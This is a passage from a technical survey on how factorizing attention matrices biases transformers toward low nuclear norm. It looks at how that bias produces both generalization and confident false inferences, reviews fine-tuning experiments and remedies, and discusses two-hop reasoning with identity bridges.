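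Lyu and Li's theorem on homogeneous models still applies, since doubling all the weights multiplies every score by eight. The weights therefore still approach the direction of a KKT point, but of a different problem:

minimize ½(‖W_O‖_F² + ‖W_V‖_F² + ‖k‖²) subject to every margin being at least 1.

This cost is not a function of the nuclear norm alone, and no convex problem is known to replace it. A rough calculation is possible if we assume that the cheapest solution treats all pairs alike, all training subjects alike and all test subjects alike. For given attention weights, the earlier calculation then goes through with m_train/k_train² and m_test/k_test² in place of the numbers of subjects. Choosing the cheapest attention weights as well changes the margin on an unseen implication from min(√(m_train/m_test), 1) to min((m_train/m_test)^⅔, 1):

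| m_train : m_test | Margin with fixed attention | Margin with trained attention, assuming symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 : 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 : 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

When test subjects outnumber training subjects, the smallest-norm solution gives each test subject less attention. Their value vectors must then be longer, so copying the implication to them adds more to the norm. The margin stays positive, but the square root in the original theorem probably depends on fixing the attention. The direct evidence that the factorized model generalizes with trained attention is experimental. Huang and colleagues report a test loss of zero for a model whose listed parameters include the key-query matrix.

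*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) is the closest later analysis, though it concerns a different task. Vashisht and Ramaswamy compare four versions of a one-layer softmax model, with the query-key and output-value pairs of matrices each either merged or separate. They show that if W_O and W_V start balanced, their product follows the same gradient as a merged matrix, but with each update rescaled by an amount that grows with the product. Their training sequences mix tokens that reveal the correct answer with tokens that do not. All four versions predicted well, but those with a merged output-value matrix attended mostly to the informative tokens, while the fully factorized version often answered correctly with little attention on them.

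To find out why, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the share of attention on the informative tokens and trained only the output and value weights. With separate matrices, a share of 0.2 was enough to bring the loss close to zero, so sharper attention could reduce it little further. A merged matrix learned more slowly, so sharper attention could keep reducing the loss for longer. Merging can thus change where a head attends even when its predictions stay the same. But their test sequences come from the same distribution as the training data, so the results do not cover unseen implications.

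Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) study transfer between subjects in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 256 subjects, then fine-tuned it on half of them to answer in a new prompt format. It could then answer in this format about the other half. However, the model had already seen the facts about those subjects, so it had to learn a new way to retrieve them rather than a new implication.

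### Separate keys and queries

Theorists first noticed the effect of merging matrices in the other pair, the key and query matrices. In *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) studied a softmax head that must pick out the most useful token in each sequence. The margin here is the difference between that token's pre-softmax attention score and any other token's. They found that training a merged key-query matrix favors a small Frobenius norm, while training the keys and queries separately favors a small nuclear norm.

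For separate matrices, they found the weights with the lowest loss under a cap on their norm, then let the cap grow, rather than following gradient descent itself. In *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024) confirmed the nuclear-norm result for gradient flow. Their proof covers binary classification and requires the useless tokens in a sequence to be equally useless. It also assumes that the direction of the weights converges and that the key and query matrices start either diagonal or suitably aligned with the data. Both papers keep fixed the part of the model that turns attended tokens into predictions, so they leave out the interaction that makes the factorized model hard to analyze.

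Both of Huang and colleagues' models merge the keys and queries into one matrix, W_KQ, but this should matter little for their task. Every question ends with the same marker, so only one column of W_KQ affects the answers, and the nuclear and Frobenius norms of a single column are equal. Separating the keys and queries could therefore change how fast the head learns, but not which solution has the smallest norm. If questions ended in different tokens, minimizing the two norms could lead to different attention patterns.

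### Which earlier results depend on merging

Huang and colleagues warn theorists to be cautious about merging matrices when studying training. How much their warning affects an earlier result depends on the specific claim.

One case is the reversal curse, the failure of a language model that has learned "Tom is the parent of John" to conclude that John is the child of Tom. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, first analyze a model without attention. Each token has a fixed random vector, and the logit of y after x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a single trained matrix. The training data contain many pairs in both directions and one pair in one direction only. If the vectors are long enough, then with high probability

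reversal loss now / reversal loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε,

where ε can be as small as we like. With ε = 0.01, for example, cutting the training loss by a factor of 10,000 leaves the reversal loss at no less than 91% of its starting value. One-hot vectors make the reason plain, because the score of B after A and the score of A after B are then two different entries of Θ.

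Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer with three-token sentences such as "A → B". In their model, the last token of the prompt does not attend to itself, so the head gives all its attention to the first entity, whatever its key-query matrix. They merge the value, output and embedding matrices into one table of scores that starts at zero. If B never appears in a training prompt, its row in the table stays at zero, and the model assigns the correct reversed answer no more probability than a uniform guess over the vocabulary would.

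Keeping the output and value matrices separate would not remove this obstacle. With one-hot vectors, B has two trained vectors, one in W_O for when it is the answer and one in W_V for when it is part of a prompt. Training on "A → B" changes only B's vector in W_O. The result could change if both roles shared a trained embedding, a possibility the merged table hides. But Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer transformer based on the GPT-2 architecture on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. It did no better than uniform guessing on the 60 missing reversals, so the reversal curse does not seem to be an artifact of merging the matrices.

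They also suggest more broadly that a model may need to see B after A in a training sequence before it can predict B from A. This conclusion is less secure, because the factorized model predicts "French" from "Raul" even though "French" never follows "Raul" in the training data. They also prove that training on "A → B" and "B → C" does not teach their one-layer model to predict C directly from A. Separate matrices alone do not fix this, because nothing connects B's vector as an answer with its vector in a prompt. *Feature Resemblance* shows that training examples that map B to itself can supply this connection in a simplified model. In a merged matrix, such examples would change only the scores for prompts that contain B, so they would not help the model predict C from A.

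The storage results of Nichani and colleagues for factual recall still hold when the attention weights are also trained, because they concern what some choice of weights can do, not what training finds. Their construction uses W_OV as an associative memory. For each pair of an input and an answer, it adds the product of the answer's vector and the transposed input vector to W_OV. Multiplying W_OV by an input's vector then returns the matching answer's vector plus some interference from the other pairs. With random vectors of length d, the interference is small enough to store nearly d² pairs, whereas one-hot vectors allow only d.

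Their results about training do use merged matrices, with the uniform start described above. They prove that the training loss approaches zero and that, if subjects greatly outnumber relations, the model passes through a stage in which it ignores the subject. When asked for the capital of France, it spreads its probability over capitals in general. In an experiment with 16 subjects, four relations and eight possible answers per relation, the loss paused near ln 8, or about 2.1, before falling to zero. With that many relations and answers, the theorem requires at least 128 subjects, so the stage also occurs outside the proof's conditions. A softmax head with random embeddings showed a similar stage.

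The order of learning would probably be the same in a factorized model, since the factorized model with fixed attention also first learns which kind of answer a relation requires. The proof that the loss reaches zero would need a different starting point, because a factorized model with uniform weights cannot separate the answers to one relation. Huang and colleagues nevertheless cite an extension of this proof to justify their assumption that the training loss falls low enough in both models. Nichani and colleagues train on every triple, so their theorems do not cover withheld triples.

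## How the same bias produces confident false answers

In the task with four people, we can replace "speaks" with "codes in", "French" with "Java" and "Japanese" with "Python". The training data now include the facts that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, and that Raul lives in Paris. The factorized model predicts that Raul codes in Java, just as it predicted that he speaks French. Huang and colleagues use a similar pair of examples to argue that one mechanism produces both generalization and hallucination. They count "French" as generalization because living in Paris and speaking French are causally related, and "Java" as hallucination because living in Paris and coding in Java are not.

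The renaming doesn't change the mathematics, because the equations depend only on how many subjects appear with each fact and how many of those also appear with the implication. A model could distinguish a dependable pairing from a coincidence if some Parisians in the training data coded in Python, or if its weights already encoded how people choose a programming language. The simplified model has neither kind of evidence, because every training subject follows the pairing and the weights start with no information about the world.

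An inference about a new subject is reliable if the pairing of facts also holds outside the training data, even if neither fact causes the other. For example, a person's time zone and telephone prefix do not cause each other, but inferring one from the other usually gives the right answer because both depend on where the person lives.

### From margin to confidence

The margin formula also predicts how confident the false answer will be. Suppose there are five pairs, and therefore ten possible answers, with four training subjects and 16 test subjects per pair. The test margin is then half the smallest training margin. Once training has lengthened the weights until the smallest training margin is 10, the paired answer for a test subject leads each of the nine other answers by at least 5. Each of those gets at most e^−5, or 0.0067, times its probability, so the probability of the paired answer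 is at least

1 / (1 + 9e^−5) = 0.943.

The explicit solution gives a little more. The lead is 5 over the four other implications, 6 over the subject's own fact and 16 over the other facts, which makes the probability 0.971. Longer training raises both figures:

| Smallest training margin | Test margin | Probability of the paired answer, lower bound | Probability in the explicit solution |
|---|---|---|---|
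| 2 | 1 | 23% | 34% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 58% | 72% |
| 10 | 5 | 94% | 97% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.96% | 99.98% |

Under plain gradient descent, margins grow logarithmically with training time, so raising the smallest training margin from 10 to 20 takes roughly 20,000 times as long as reaching 10.

Now suppose the pairing is a coincidence, and the test subjects' programming languages are spread evenly over the five options whatever their city. Predictions that follow the pairing are then right one time in five, no better than guessing. The non-factorized model, at the same training margin of 10, gives each of the five languages a probability of about 19%, which matches its accuracy. The factorized model is right equally often but gives its answer a probability of 97%. Its average test loss is about 4.0, compared with 1.6 for the non-factorized model, and rises to about 8 when the training margin reaches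 20. In this case, the bias toward a small nuclear norm makes the model badly overconfident without making it wrong more often.

### Five language models and invented people

These figures describe the simplified model at the end of training. To see whether pretrained language models also learn arbitrary pairings, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They invented 100 names and, for each topic, assigned 20 names to each of five pairs. The training data contained a fact about each of the 100 people, such as "Daniel Gray was born in Brazil", but implications for only 20 of them, four from each pair, such as "Daniel Gray codes in Assembly". They tested the models on the implications for the other 80 people.

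One topic paired cities with the languages people speak there. A counterfactual version mismatched them, for example pairing Paris with Mandarin and Berlin with French. The other three topics paired countries of birth with programming languages, professions with disliked colors, and sports with favorite music.

For each question, the researchers ordered the ten candidate answers by the probability that the model gave them and recorded the position of the paired answer, counting from 0. The table gives the mean rank over three runs, with the standard error in brackets:

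| Topic | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | OLMo-7B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and language | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.07 (0.03) | 0.13 (0.01) |
| City and wrong language | 0.19 (0.20) | 1.18 (0.61) | 2.10 (0.01) | 1.33 (0.49) | 4.55 (2.33) |
| Country and code | 0.19 (0.07) | 0.77 (0.10) | 1.48 (0.52) | 0.15 (0.13) | 3.63 (1.10) |
| Profession and color | 1.64 (0.01) | 0.93 (0.21) | 1.15 (0.56) | 1.84 (0.23) | 0.82 (0.34) |
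| Sport and music | 0.56 (0.01) | 0.63 (0.22) | 1.28 (0.13) | 0.17 (0.01) | 0.40 (0.08) |

For comparison, ranking all ten candidates at random gives a mean rank of 4.5. A model that has learned only that a programming language follows "codes in", and guesses among the five, gets 2.0. A model that ranks the five languages the same way for every test subject also gets 2.0, because each language is the paired answer for one fifth of the subjects.

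Several mean ranks are far below 2.0. Gemma reached 0.19 on two of the fictitious topics, and OLMo did slightly better on two. A mean rank of 0.19 implies that the paired answer came first for at least 81% of the questions, because each question where it did not adds at least 1 to the sum of the ranks. Guessing within the category would put it first 20% of the time. These models had clearly learned arbitrary pairings from four examples each and applied them to new people.

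Other results show little or no learned pairing, although they appear under the heading "Hallucination". OLMo's 1.84 for professions and colors is within one standard error of 2.0, the average for guessing within the category. Qwen's 4.55 for mismatched languages is about what a random order of all ten candidates would give. It is above 4, the worst possible average for a model that always ranks languages above cities, so Qwen had not reliably learned which kind of answer to give. Its 3.63 for countries and programming languages is also worse than guessing within the category.

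Mistral's mean rank of 2.10 for mismatched languages is harder to interpret. A model that ignored the new pairing and relied on pretraining would rank the city's real language first. If it then guessed among the other four, the paired language would have a mean rank of 2.5. So 2.10 could reflect a weak effect of the new pairing or no effect.

The borderline results are even weaker evidence because the researchers tried six learning rates for each model and topic and kept the one that ranked best on the test questions. Suppose a model orders the five implications at random for each fact, independently in every run. Its average rank over five facts and three runs then has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.37, and the best of six such averages will typically be near 1.5. By this rough calculation, Gemma's 1.64 and OLMo's 1.84 are unremarkable. Gemma's small standard error does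 not rule out luck, since all its runs started from the same pretrained weights and could share the same accidental associations between professions and colors. Choosing the learning rates on a separate set of validation subjects would have avoided the selection problem.

The near-perfect results in the first row have another weakness. All five models had probably learned from pretraining that people in Paris speak French, so they could infer Raul's language from his city without any of the 20 implications in the fine-tuning data. Huang and colleagues suggest that agreement with pretrained knowledge made these pairs easier. A run without the 20 implications would show how much they contributed. Without that run, the row is weak evidence that the models learned real pairs by the same mechanism as arbitrary ones.

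Mean rank also doesn't measure confidence. The table would look the same whether the top answer among ten had a probability of 99% or 15%.

### A test with real names

Huang and colleagues ran a second experiment with PopQA, a collection of questions about real people and things. They sampled 500 people and randomly paired ten places of birth with ten sports. Half the people were training subjects, so the theory predicts a test margin as large as the training margin. The data were questions and answers, such as "In what city was Antoine Richard born?" with the answer "Vinga".

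With 20 candidates, a random order gives a mean rank of 9.5, and guessing among the ten sports gives 4.5. All five models did better:

| Model | Mean rank of the paired sport | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.36 | 0.70 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.29 | 4.26 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 3.30 | 0.62 |

The standard error for Llama must be a mistake, because three non-negative ranks that average 2.29 can have a standard error of at most 2.29, reached when two of them are zero. The evidence is otherwise more consistent than in the first experiment, because every model's average rank is below what guessing within the category would give. The pairing was random, so the models could not have learned it in pretraining, and pretraining may have worked against it where a model knew a person's actual sport. But only the names and the two lists of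 answers come from the real world, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training text contains coincidences regular enough to mislead a model.

### Correlations with exceptions

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case, in which the correlation had exceptions and they could measure confidence. They generated profiles of 20,000 people with six attributes, including birth city, university and employer. A person's surname determined the linked attribute with probability ρ. Otherwise, the researchers drew the attribute at random. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on half of the profiles, then asked them about people who were not in the training data.

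The researchers tested whether five methods could detect false answers. Three used the probabilities of the generated tokens, one used attention scores, and one was a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations). Some worked well when ρ was 0, but most were unreliable when it was 0.9. The same happened when the researchers added the profiles to the pretrained model SmolLM2-1.7B. The simplified theory suggests why methods based on probabilities would fail. If a surname appears with a particular birth city in most of the training data, the model would give that city a high probability for a new person with the surname, so the false answer would look like a remembered fact.

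The researchers could not set ρ in existing large models, including GPT-5. Instead, they used questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured how often the entities in the question and in the model's answer occur in the same Wikipedia articles. When this overlap was higher, the models rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently over ten attempts. In two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, most detection methods did little better than chance at the highest overlap. This evidence is weaker than that from the controlled experiment because entities also appear together when they are truly related, and the overlap measure does not distinguish these cases from coincidences.

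Wang and colleagues also analyze kernel regression, a method that predicts a label from the labels of similar training examples. In a simplified setting, they prove that versions that generalize well must rely on the correlations and become overconfident about unseen cases. A version that treats almost no examples as similar memorizes its training data instead. Its false answers are easy to detect, but it can barely generalize. The two attention heads differ in much the same way. The non-factorized model is correctly uncertain about which language Raul codes in, but for the same reason it cannot infer which language he speaks.

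### Is the answer a hallucination?

Whether "Raul codes in Java" is a hallucination depends on the definition. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a dictionary definition that requires a response to be "plausible but false or misleading". *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by the computer scientist Adam Kalai, defines hallucination as false information that a model outputs. The answer about Raul hardly meets either definition, because Raul is invented and no fact about his programming makes the answer false. Huang and colleagues score the paired answer as correct, so a model that always produces this "hallucination" gets the best possible mean rank, 0.

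*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions another common definition of hallucination, which counts output that has no grounding in the training data or the prompt. The model's false answer does not fit this definition, because every training subject with the same fact also has the same implication. If programming languages were independent of country and equally common, the chance that all four training subjects agreed in each of the five countries would be about three in 100 billion. A statistician with only these data would conclude that country and language were linked and make the same prediction as the model. On this view, the model is doing ordinary induction from misleading evidence, and the fault lies with the data.

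Other papers classify errors by their cause. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts false statements that come from spurious correlations as hallucinations, for example when a model names a company's former chief executive because the two names often appeared together. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a category that includes facts taken out of their original setting. Its example is a call to a nonexistent function, sklearn.metrics.fscore, which a model might produce because tutorials discuss the "F1-score" alongside the library. If the answer "Java" is false, it fits both definitions well.

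There is also reason to expect better of a pretrained model, which has read a great deal about programmers and could have learned that their country of birth does not determine which language they use. A person who knew this would suspect that someone had constructed the 20 examples, or at least would not extend the pattern to everyone.

The other reason is that the confidence does not depend on the amount of evidence as it should. Suppose someone considers each country separately and starts by treating every possible distribution of the five programming languages there as equally likely. After seeing one inhabitant who codes in Java, they should give the next one a 33% chance of coding in Java. After four such inhabitants the chance is 56%, and after 100 it is 96%. Perfect agreement in the other countries would justify higher figures, but the number of examples would still matter. In the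 factorized model, one training subject and one test subject per pair give the same margin as 100 of each, and with enough training the probability approaches 100% in both cases. With no other knowledge, "Java" is the best guess, but a single example cannot justify near certainty, so the word "hallucination" describes the model's confidence better than its choice of answer.

### Other explanations of false answers

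Huang and colleagues connect their result to earlier findings that models hallucinate after fine-tuning on new facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts unknown to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. That experiment measured how well the model still used its existing knowledge. In the fact-and-implication task, the model has no earlier knowledge about Raul to damage, so the two kinds of error may have different causes.

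Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, attribute the loss of old knowledge to interference between similar names. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed stable when they left the unknown facts out.

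They then taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers. With a million new places, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, compared with at most 4 points for the identifiers. With 10,000 places and four degrees of resemblance to real names, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. These followed the same order as the similarity of the model's internal vectors. Limited storage space would not explain this pattern, because the model learned the same number of facts in each case.

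Their explanation uses the same kind of associative memory as the factual-recall model of Nichani and colleagues. If the model takes a small training step of size η on a new subject j with answer a, the score of answer y for an old subject h changes by

η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ ⟨k_j, k_h⟩,

where k_j and k_h are the subjects' vectors, u_y and u_a are the answers' vectors, and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece thus pushes Milan toward Greece to the extent that the vectors for Bergadena and Milan overlap.

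With one-hot vectors, ⟨k_j, k_h⟩ is zero for any two different subjects, so this kind of interference cannot occur in the simplified task. The factorized model still gives Raul a false implication, because the answer vectors are trainable and affect every subject's scores. Overlapping names and shared answer vectors are separate sources of error, and a real model can have both.

Two further explanations predict errors that do not depend on which fact the model learned about a subject. According to *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), a model's false answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers in its unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. The model might therefore name the same default programming language for every unfamiliar person.

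*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) describes a related effect called priming. The researchers inserted 1,320 unusual texts, one at a time, into the training of language models. After learning a text that associated joy with the color vermilion, a model also used "vermilion" for skin, sand and polluted water. Priming was common when the model had given the key word a probability below about one in 1,000 before training, and three exposures were enough to produce it. The researchers could not explain the mechanism. In one family of models, priming grew with memorization of the text, but in two others it did not.

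A shared default or a primed word would raise the same answers for all test subjects. In the experiments with five pairs, this gives a mean rank of exactly 2.0 if the model ranks all the implications above the facts. Neither effect alone can explain the mean ranks of 0.19 for Gemma and 0.15 for OLMo, where the answer depended on the person's city or country. Results near 2.0 fit a default answer and guessing equally well.

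Kalai and colleagues begin with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They show that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. If a pretrained model's probabilities are well calibrated, its rate of false answers on such facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

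They also argue that later training doesn't remove these errors because most tests reward guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" scores zero, so any guess with some chance of being right does better on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, keeps this two-part explanation. However, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the analysis names both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess but doesn't separate their effects in an experiment.

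The two theories cover different situations. No other fact about a person helps predict their birthday, so a well-calibrated model would spread its probability over many dates. In the fact-and-implication task, the data contain a pattern, and the model becomes confident by following it. No one rewards the simplified model for guessing on the test questions, and it has no way to abstain. So confident false answers can arise without the incentives that Kalai and colleagues describe, although those incentives may make them more common in deployed models.

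### Remedies that researchers have tested

Huang and colleagues leave prevention to future work. Merging the output and value matrices would stop the false inferences in the simplified model, but it would also stop the correct ones. Adding counterexamples is more promising because exceptions to a pairing sharply weaken the inference. But in the earlier example, with one exception among four training subjects, the paired answer still ranked first. Nobody has measured how many exceptions it would take to prevent false inferences in a large language model.

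Another approach is to train the model to say "I don't know". *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* reports that changing the answers in unfamiliar fine-tuning examples changes how the model later responds to unfamiliar questions. Wang and colleagues found that training a model to refuse works less well when a correlation suggests an answer. They added examples in which the correct response to a question about an unknown person was "I don't know". As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about other unknown people and recalled fewer facts about known ones. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

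Sun and colleagues reduced priming in two ways. One method was to rewrite a surprising text so that intermediate statements led up to its key word, making the word less improbable. On the 48 texts with the strongest priming, this lowered the median priming score by 75% in PALM-2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama models. The other method was to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes from training. This lowered the median score in PALM-2 by 96%, while the model largely retained the text and predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. It is unclear why removing the largest changes helps. These tests did not measure pairings between facts and implications, so removing those changes might leave the false inference in place or remove useful inferences along with it.

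Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation to reduce the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to about 2. They saved a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalized later versions for predictions that differed from the copy's. The model still learned almost as many new facts. Stronger weight decay hardly helped. Training only the attention layers also protected old knowledge, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. In realistic instruction tuning, accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points with ordinary training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

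Self-distillation probably would not prevent the answer "Java", because the penalty applies to predictions on the training examples, and none of them asks which language Raul codes in. Attention-only training might prevent it, but mainly because the model would not learn where Raul lives. Mixing old data into the fine-tuning set is a common way to limit forgetting, but *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that it only partly solved that problem. It also would not supply counterexamples to a new pairing.

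Kalai and colleagues propose changing the tests so that each question states a confidence target t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) puts such rules into the prompts of open models and, as its title indicates, cautions that a model that abstains is not necessarily applying the stated threshold.

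Confidence targets also rely on the model's estimate of its chance of being right, which a coincidental pairing distorts. With a target of 90%, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9. If a model assigns a 97% probability to Raul coding in Java, its expected gain from answering is about 0.7 points. If the pairing is a coincidence and the answer is right only one time in five, the model loses an average of 7 points per question.

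## Two-step inference and the identity bridge

Suppose a model learns that Raul lives in Paris and, from a separate sentence, that Paris is in France. To say which country Raul lives in, it has to combine the two facts. In general, the task is to infer "A leads to C" after training only on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C". Researchers call this two-hop reasoning and call B the bridge entity.

This is harder for the one-layer model than inferring an implication from a fact. In that case, Paris and French were both answers, and Alice's examples linked them. Here, Paris is the answer in one sentence and part of the question in the other, and the model has separate weights for these two roles. If we replaced "Paris" with "Lyon" in every question but left it in the answers, the training problem would be exactly the same. The renamed sentences don't link Raul to France, so the model can't learn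 that link from the original ones either.

The small table used for facts and implications shows what is missing. It records how much each name in a question raises the correct answer above the alternatives of the same kind:

| | Raul | Paris (in a question) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris (as an answer) | 1 | no data |
| France | g | 1 |

Training sets only the two entries on the diagonal. The nuclear norm of this table is 2 whenever the two missing entries are equal and lie between −1 and 1, so the norm does not determine g. With several cities and a column for each relation, the norm is smallest at g = 0. A positive g would raise France's score along with Paris's, and a negative g would raise the scores of the other countries. In both cases, the "lives in" column would have to grow to keep Paris's score the highest. The model therefore gives all the countries the same score.

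Adding a training example that maps Paris to itself, called an identity bridge, fills the empty corner with a 1. Three of the four entries are then known, as they were when the model inferred Raul's language, and the nuclear norm is smallest at g = 1.

### Two-hop reasoning as analogy

*Feature Resemblance* treats this step as an analogy. If A and A′ both lead to B, and A′ also leads to C, then by analogy A leads to C. If A′ is B, the premises become "A leads to B", "B leads to B" and "B leads to C". Paris is then a training subject whose fact is Paris and whose implication is France, and Raul is a test subject with the same fact.

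If the bridge used the relation "lives in", a training sentence would read "Paris lives in Paris". This would be exactly the fact-and-implication task with one training subject per pair, and France's lead over other countries would shrink as each city gained inhabitants.

*Feature Resemblance* gives the bridge its own relation and uses "Raul, is in" as the test question. The simplified model has one softmax attention layer followed by a linear layer. Gradient descent trains the attention and value matrices first, then the linear layer. Unlike the nuclear-norm results, the theorems cover a finite number of steps. They require long token vectors, small starting weights and a small step size.

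Theorem 4 shows that if training includes the bridge, and the first-hop and bridge examples appear often enough relative to the second-hop examples, then with high probability training reaches a point where the loss is close to zero and the model answers every two-hop question correctly. Theorem 5 shows that without the bridge, the loss still gets close to zero, but the error rate on two-hop questions is 1 − 1/N throughout training, where N is the number of chains. This is the same error rate as guessing among N answers.

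The difference lies in the value matrix. With the bridge, it maps Raul and Paris to almost the same direction, so when the upper layer learns to answer "France" for Paris, it does so for Raul as well. Without the bridge, the two vectors stay nearly perpendicular. Experiments on synthetic data agreed closely:

| Model | Identity bridge | Two-hop success | Cosine similarity of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
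| GPT-2 | Yes | 99.7% | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 | No | 0% | 0.02 |
| One layer | Yes | 100% | 0.91 |
| One layer | No | 1.7% | 0.01 |

The final training loss was between about 0.07 and 0.10 in all four cases, so the models without the bridge had learned the individual facts about as well as the models with it. The GPT-2 runs trained all layers together with AdamW, a setup the theorems do not cover.

### The nuclear norm with an identity bridge

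*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) introduces the identity bridge and includes both relations in the question, as in "Raul, lives in, is in". The paper's simplified model, Emb–MLP, adds up the vectors of all the tokens in the prompt and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. This is the factorized attention head with equal, fixed attention weights, so the same theory applies, including the unproved conjecture about global minima.

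For data with one first-hop relation, they prove that the solution with the smallest nuclear norm answers every two-hop question correctly if the training data include bridges and enough chains. Without bridges in the training data, the smallest-norm solution always ranks the bridge entity above the correct answer, because the two relations in the prompt cancel out and Raul's name still favors Paris. Their proof of this failure omits some constraints on the other countries, but the conclusion holds when we include them. Both theorems also rely on the assumption that Huang and colleagues used to exclude asymmetric solutions.

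The bridge in this version has no relation token, so the prompt is just "Paris" and the answer is "Paris". The column for Paris must therefore give the city a higher score than the country by itself, which weakens the link from Raul to France. If the smallest training margin is 1, France's lead over other countries approaches about 0.54 as the number of chains grows, compared with 1 in the small table.

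Longer chains are even harder. Lin and colleagues trained Emb–MLP on the three single steps from A to D, with identity bridges for B and C, but the model did not link A to D until they added two-hop examples from A to C and from B to D.

### Several relations per subject

So far each subject had only one first-hop relation. If Raul lives in Paris but was born in Tokyo, a model should give different answers for the country where he lives and the country where he was born. Lin and colleagues varied the number of first-hop relations, C, from one to nine, with each relation leading to a different final answer for a given subject. They trained Emb–MLP, GPT-2 and three 12-layer models in the style of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. The last three were nearly perfect at C = 1, but their accuracy fell steadily as C increased.

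Emb–MLP and standard GPT-2 declined together. The researchers conclude that gradient descent's implicit bias is too weak for complex data and that GPT-2 probably uses the same shortcut as the simplified model. But Emb–MLP has a more basic limitation, because it uses the same "born in" vector for every subject. Raul's vector can raise the scores of both France and Japan, but it can't indicate which one answers which question. The countries are interchangeable in the data, so in a solution with the same symmetry, the "born in" vector raises all their scores equally. The model then gives the same country for both questions about Raul. With C relations, it can answer at most one in C questions correctly, however small its norm.

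A deeper network can avoid this by forming a single vector for "Raul, born in" that resembles the vector for Tokyo. GPT-2 recovered much of its accuracy with smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay. In two-dimensional plots, its internal vectors for a subject and relation moved toward those for the bridge entity, and accuracy rose as they did. The vectors in standard GPT-2 did not move this way. Such plots can distort distances, so they are only suggestive evidence that the regularized models reason in two steps.

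An intervention gives clearer evidence about models without the bridge. In GPT-2 with C = 2, the researchers replaced "Tokyo" in "Tokyo, is in" with the internal vector from the end of a prompt like "Raul, born in". The model could not produce the country. This GPT-2 used the same embedding for each token as input and output, so sharing an embedding was not enough to connect the two roles.

In another test, Lin and colleagues kept the bridge for only some entities and removed or mislabeled the rest. Accuracy closely matched the share of bridges they kept. Each bridge seems to help mainly with its own entity, so the model does not learn a general rule that a name means the same thing in a question as in an answer.

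In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on single facts and on two-hop questions built from some of them. It learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as a second step in training, even if the first fact had appeared only by itself. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance.

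The lower layers did form a representation of the bridge entity in these cases. But when a fact appears by itself, the lower layers already find its answer, so the upper layers learn only to pass that answer to the output. Zhang and colleagues then made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four. The weights that had learned to look up a fact from a name now also processed the intermediate result, and the model succeeded on all types of two-hop questions. Weight sharing is therefore another way to connect the two steps, besides identity bridges.

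### Why one layer is enough

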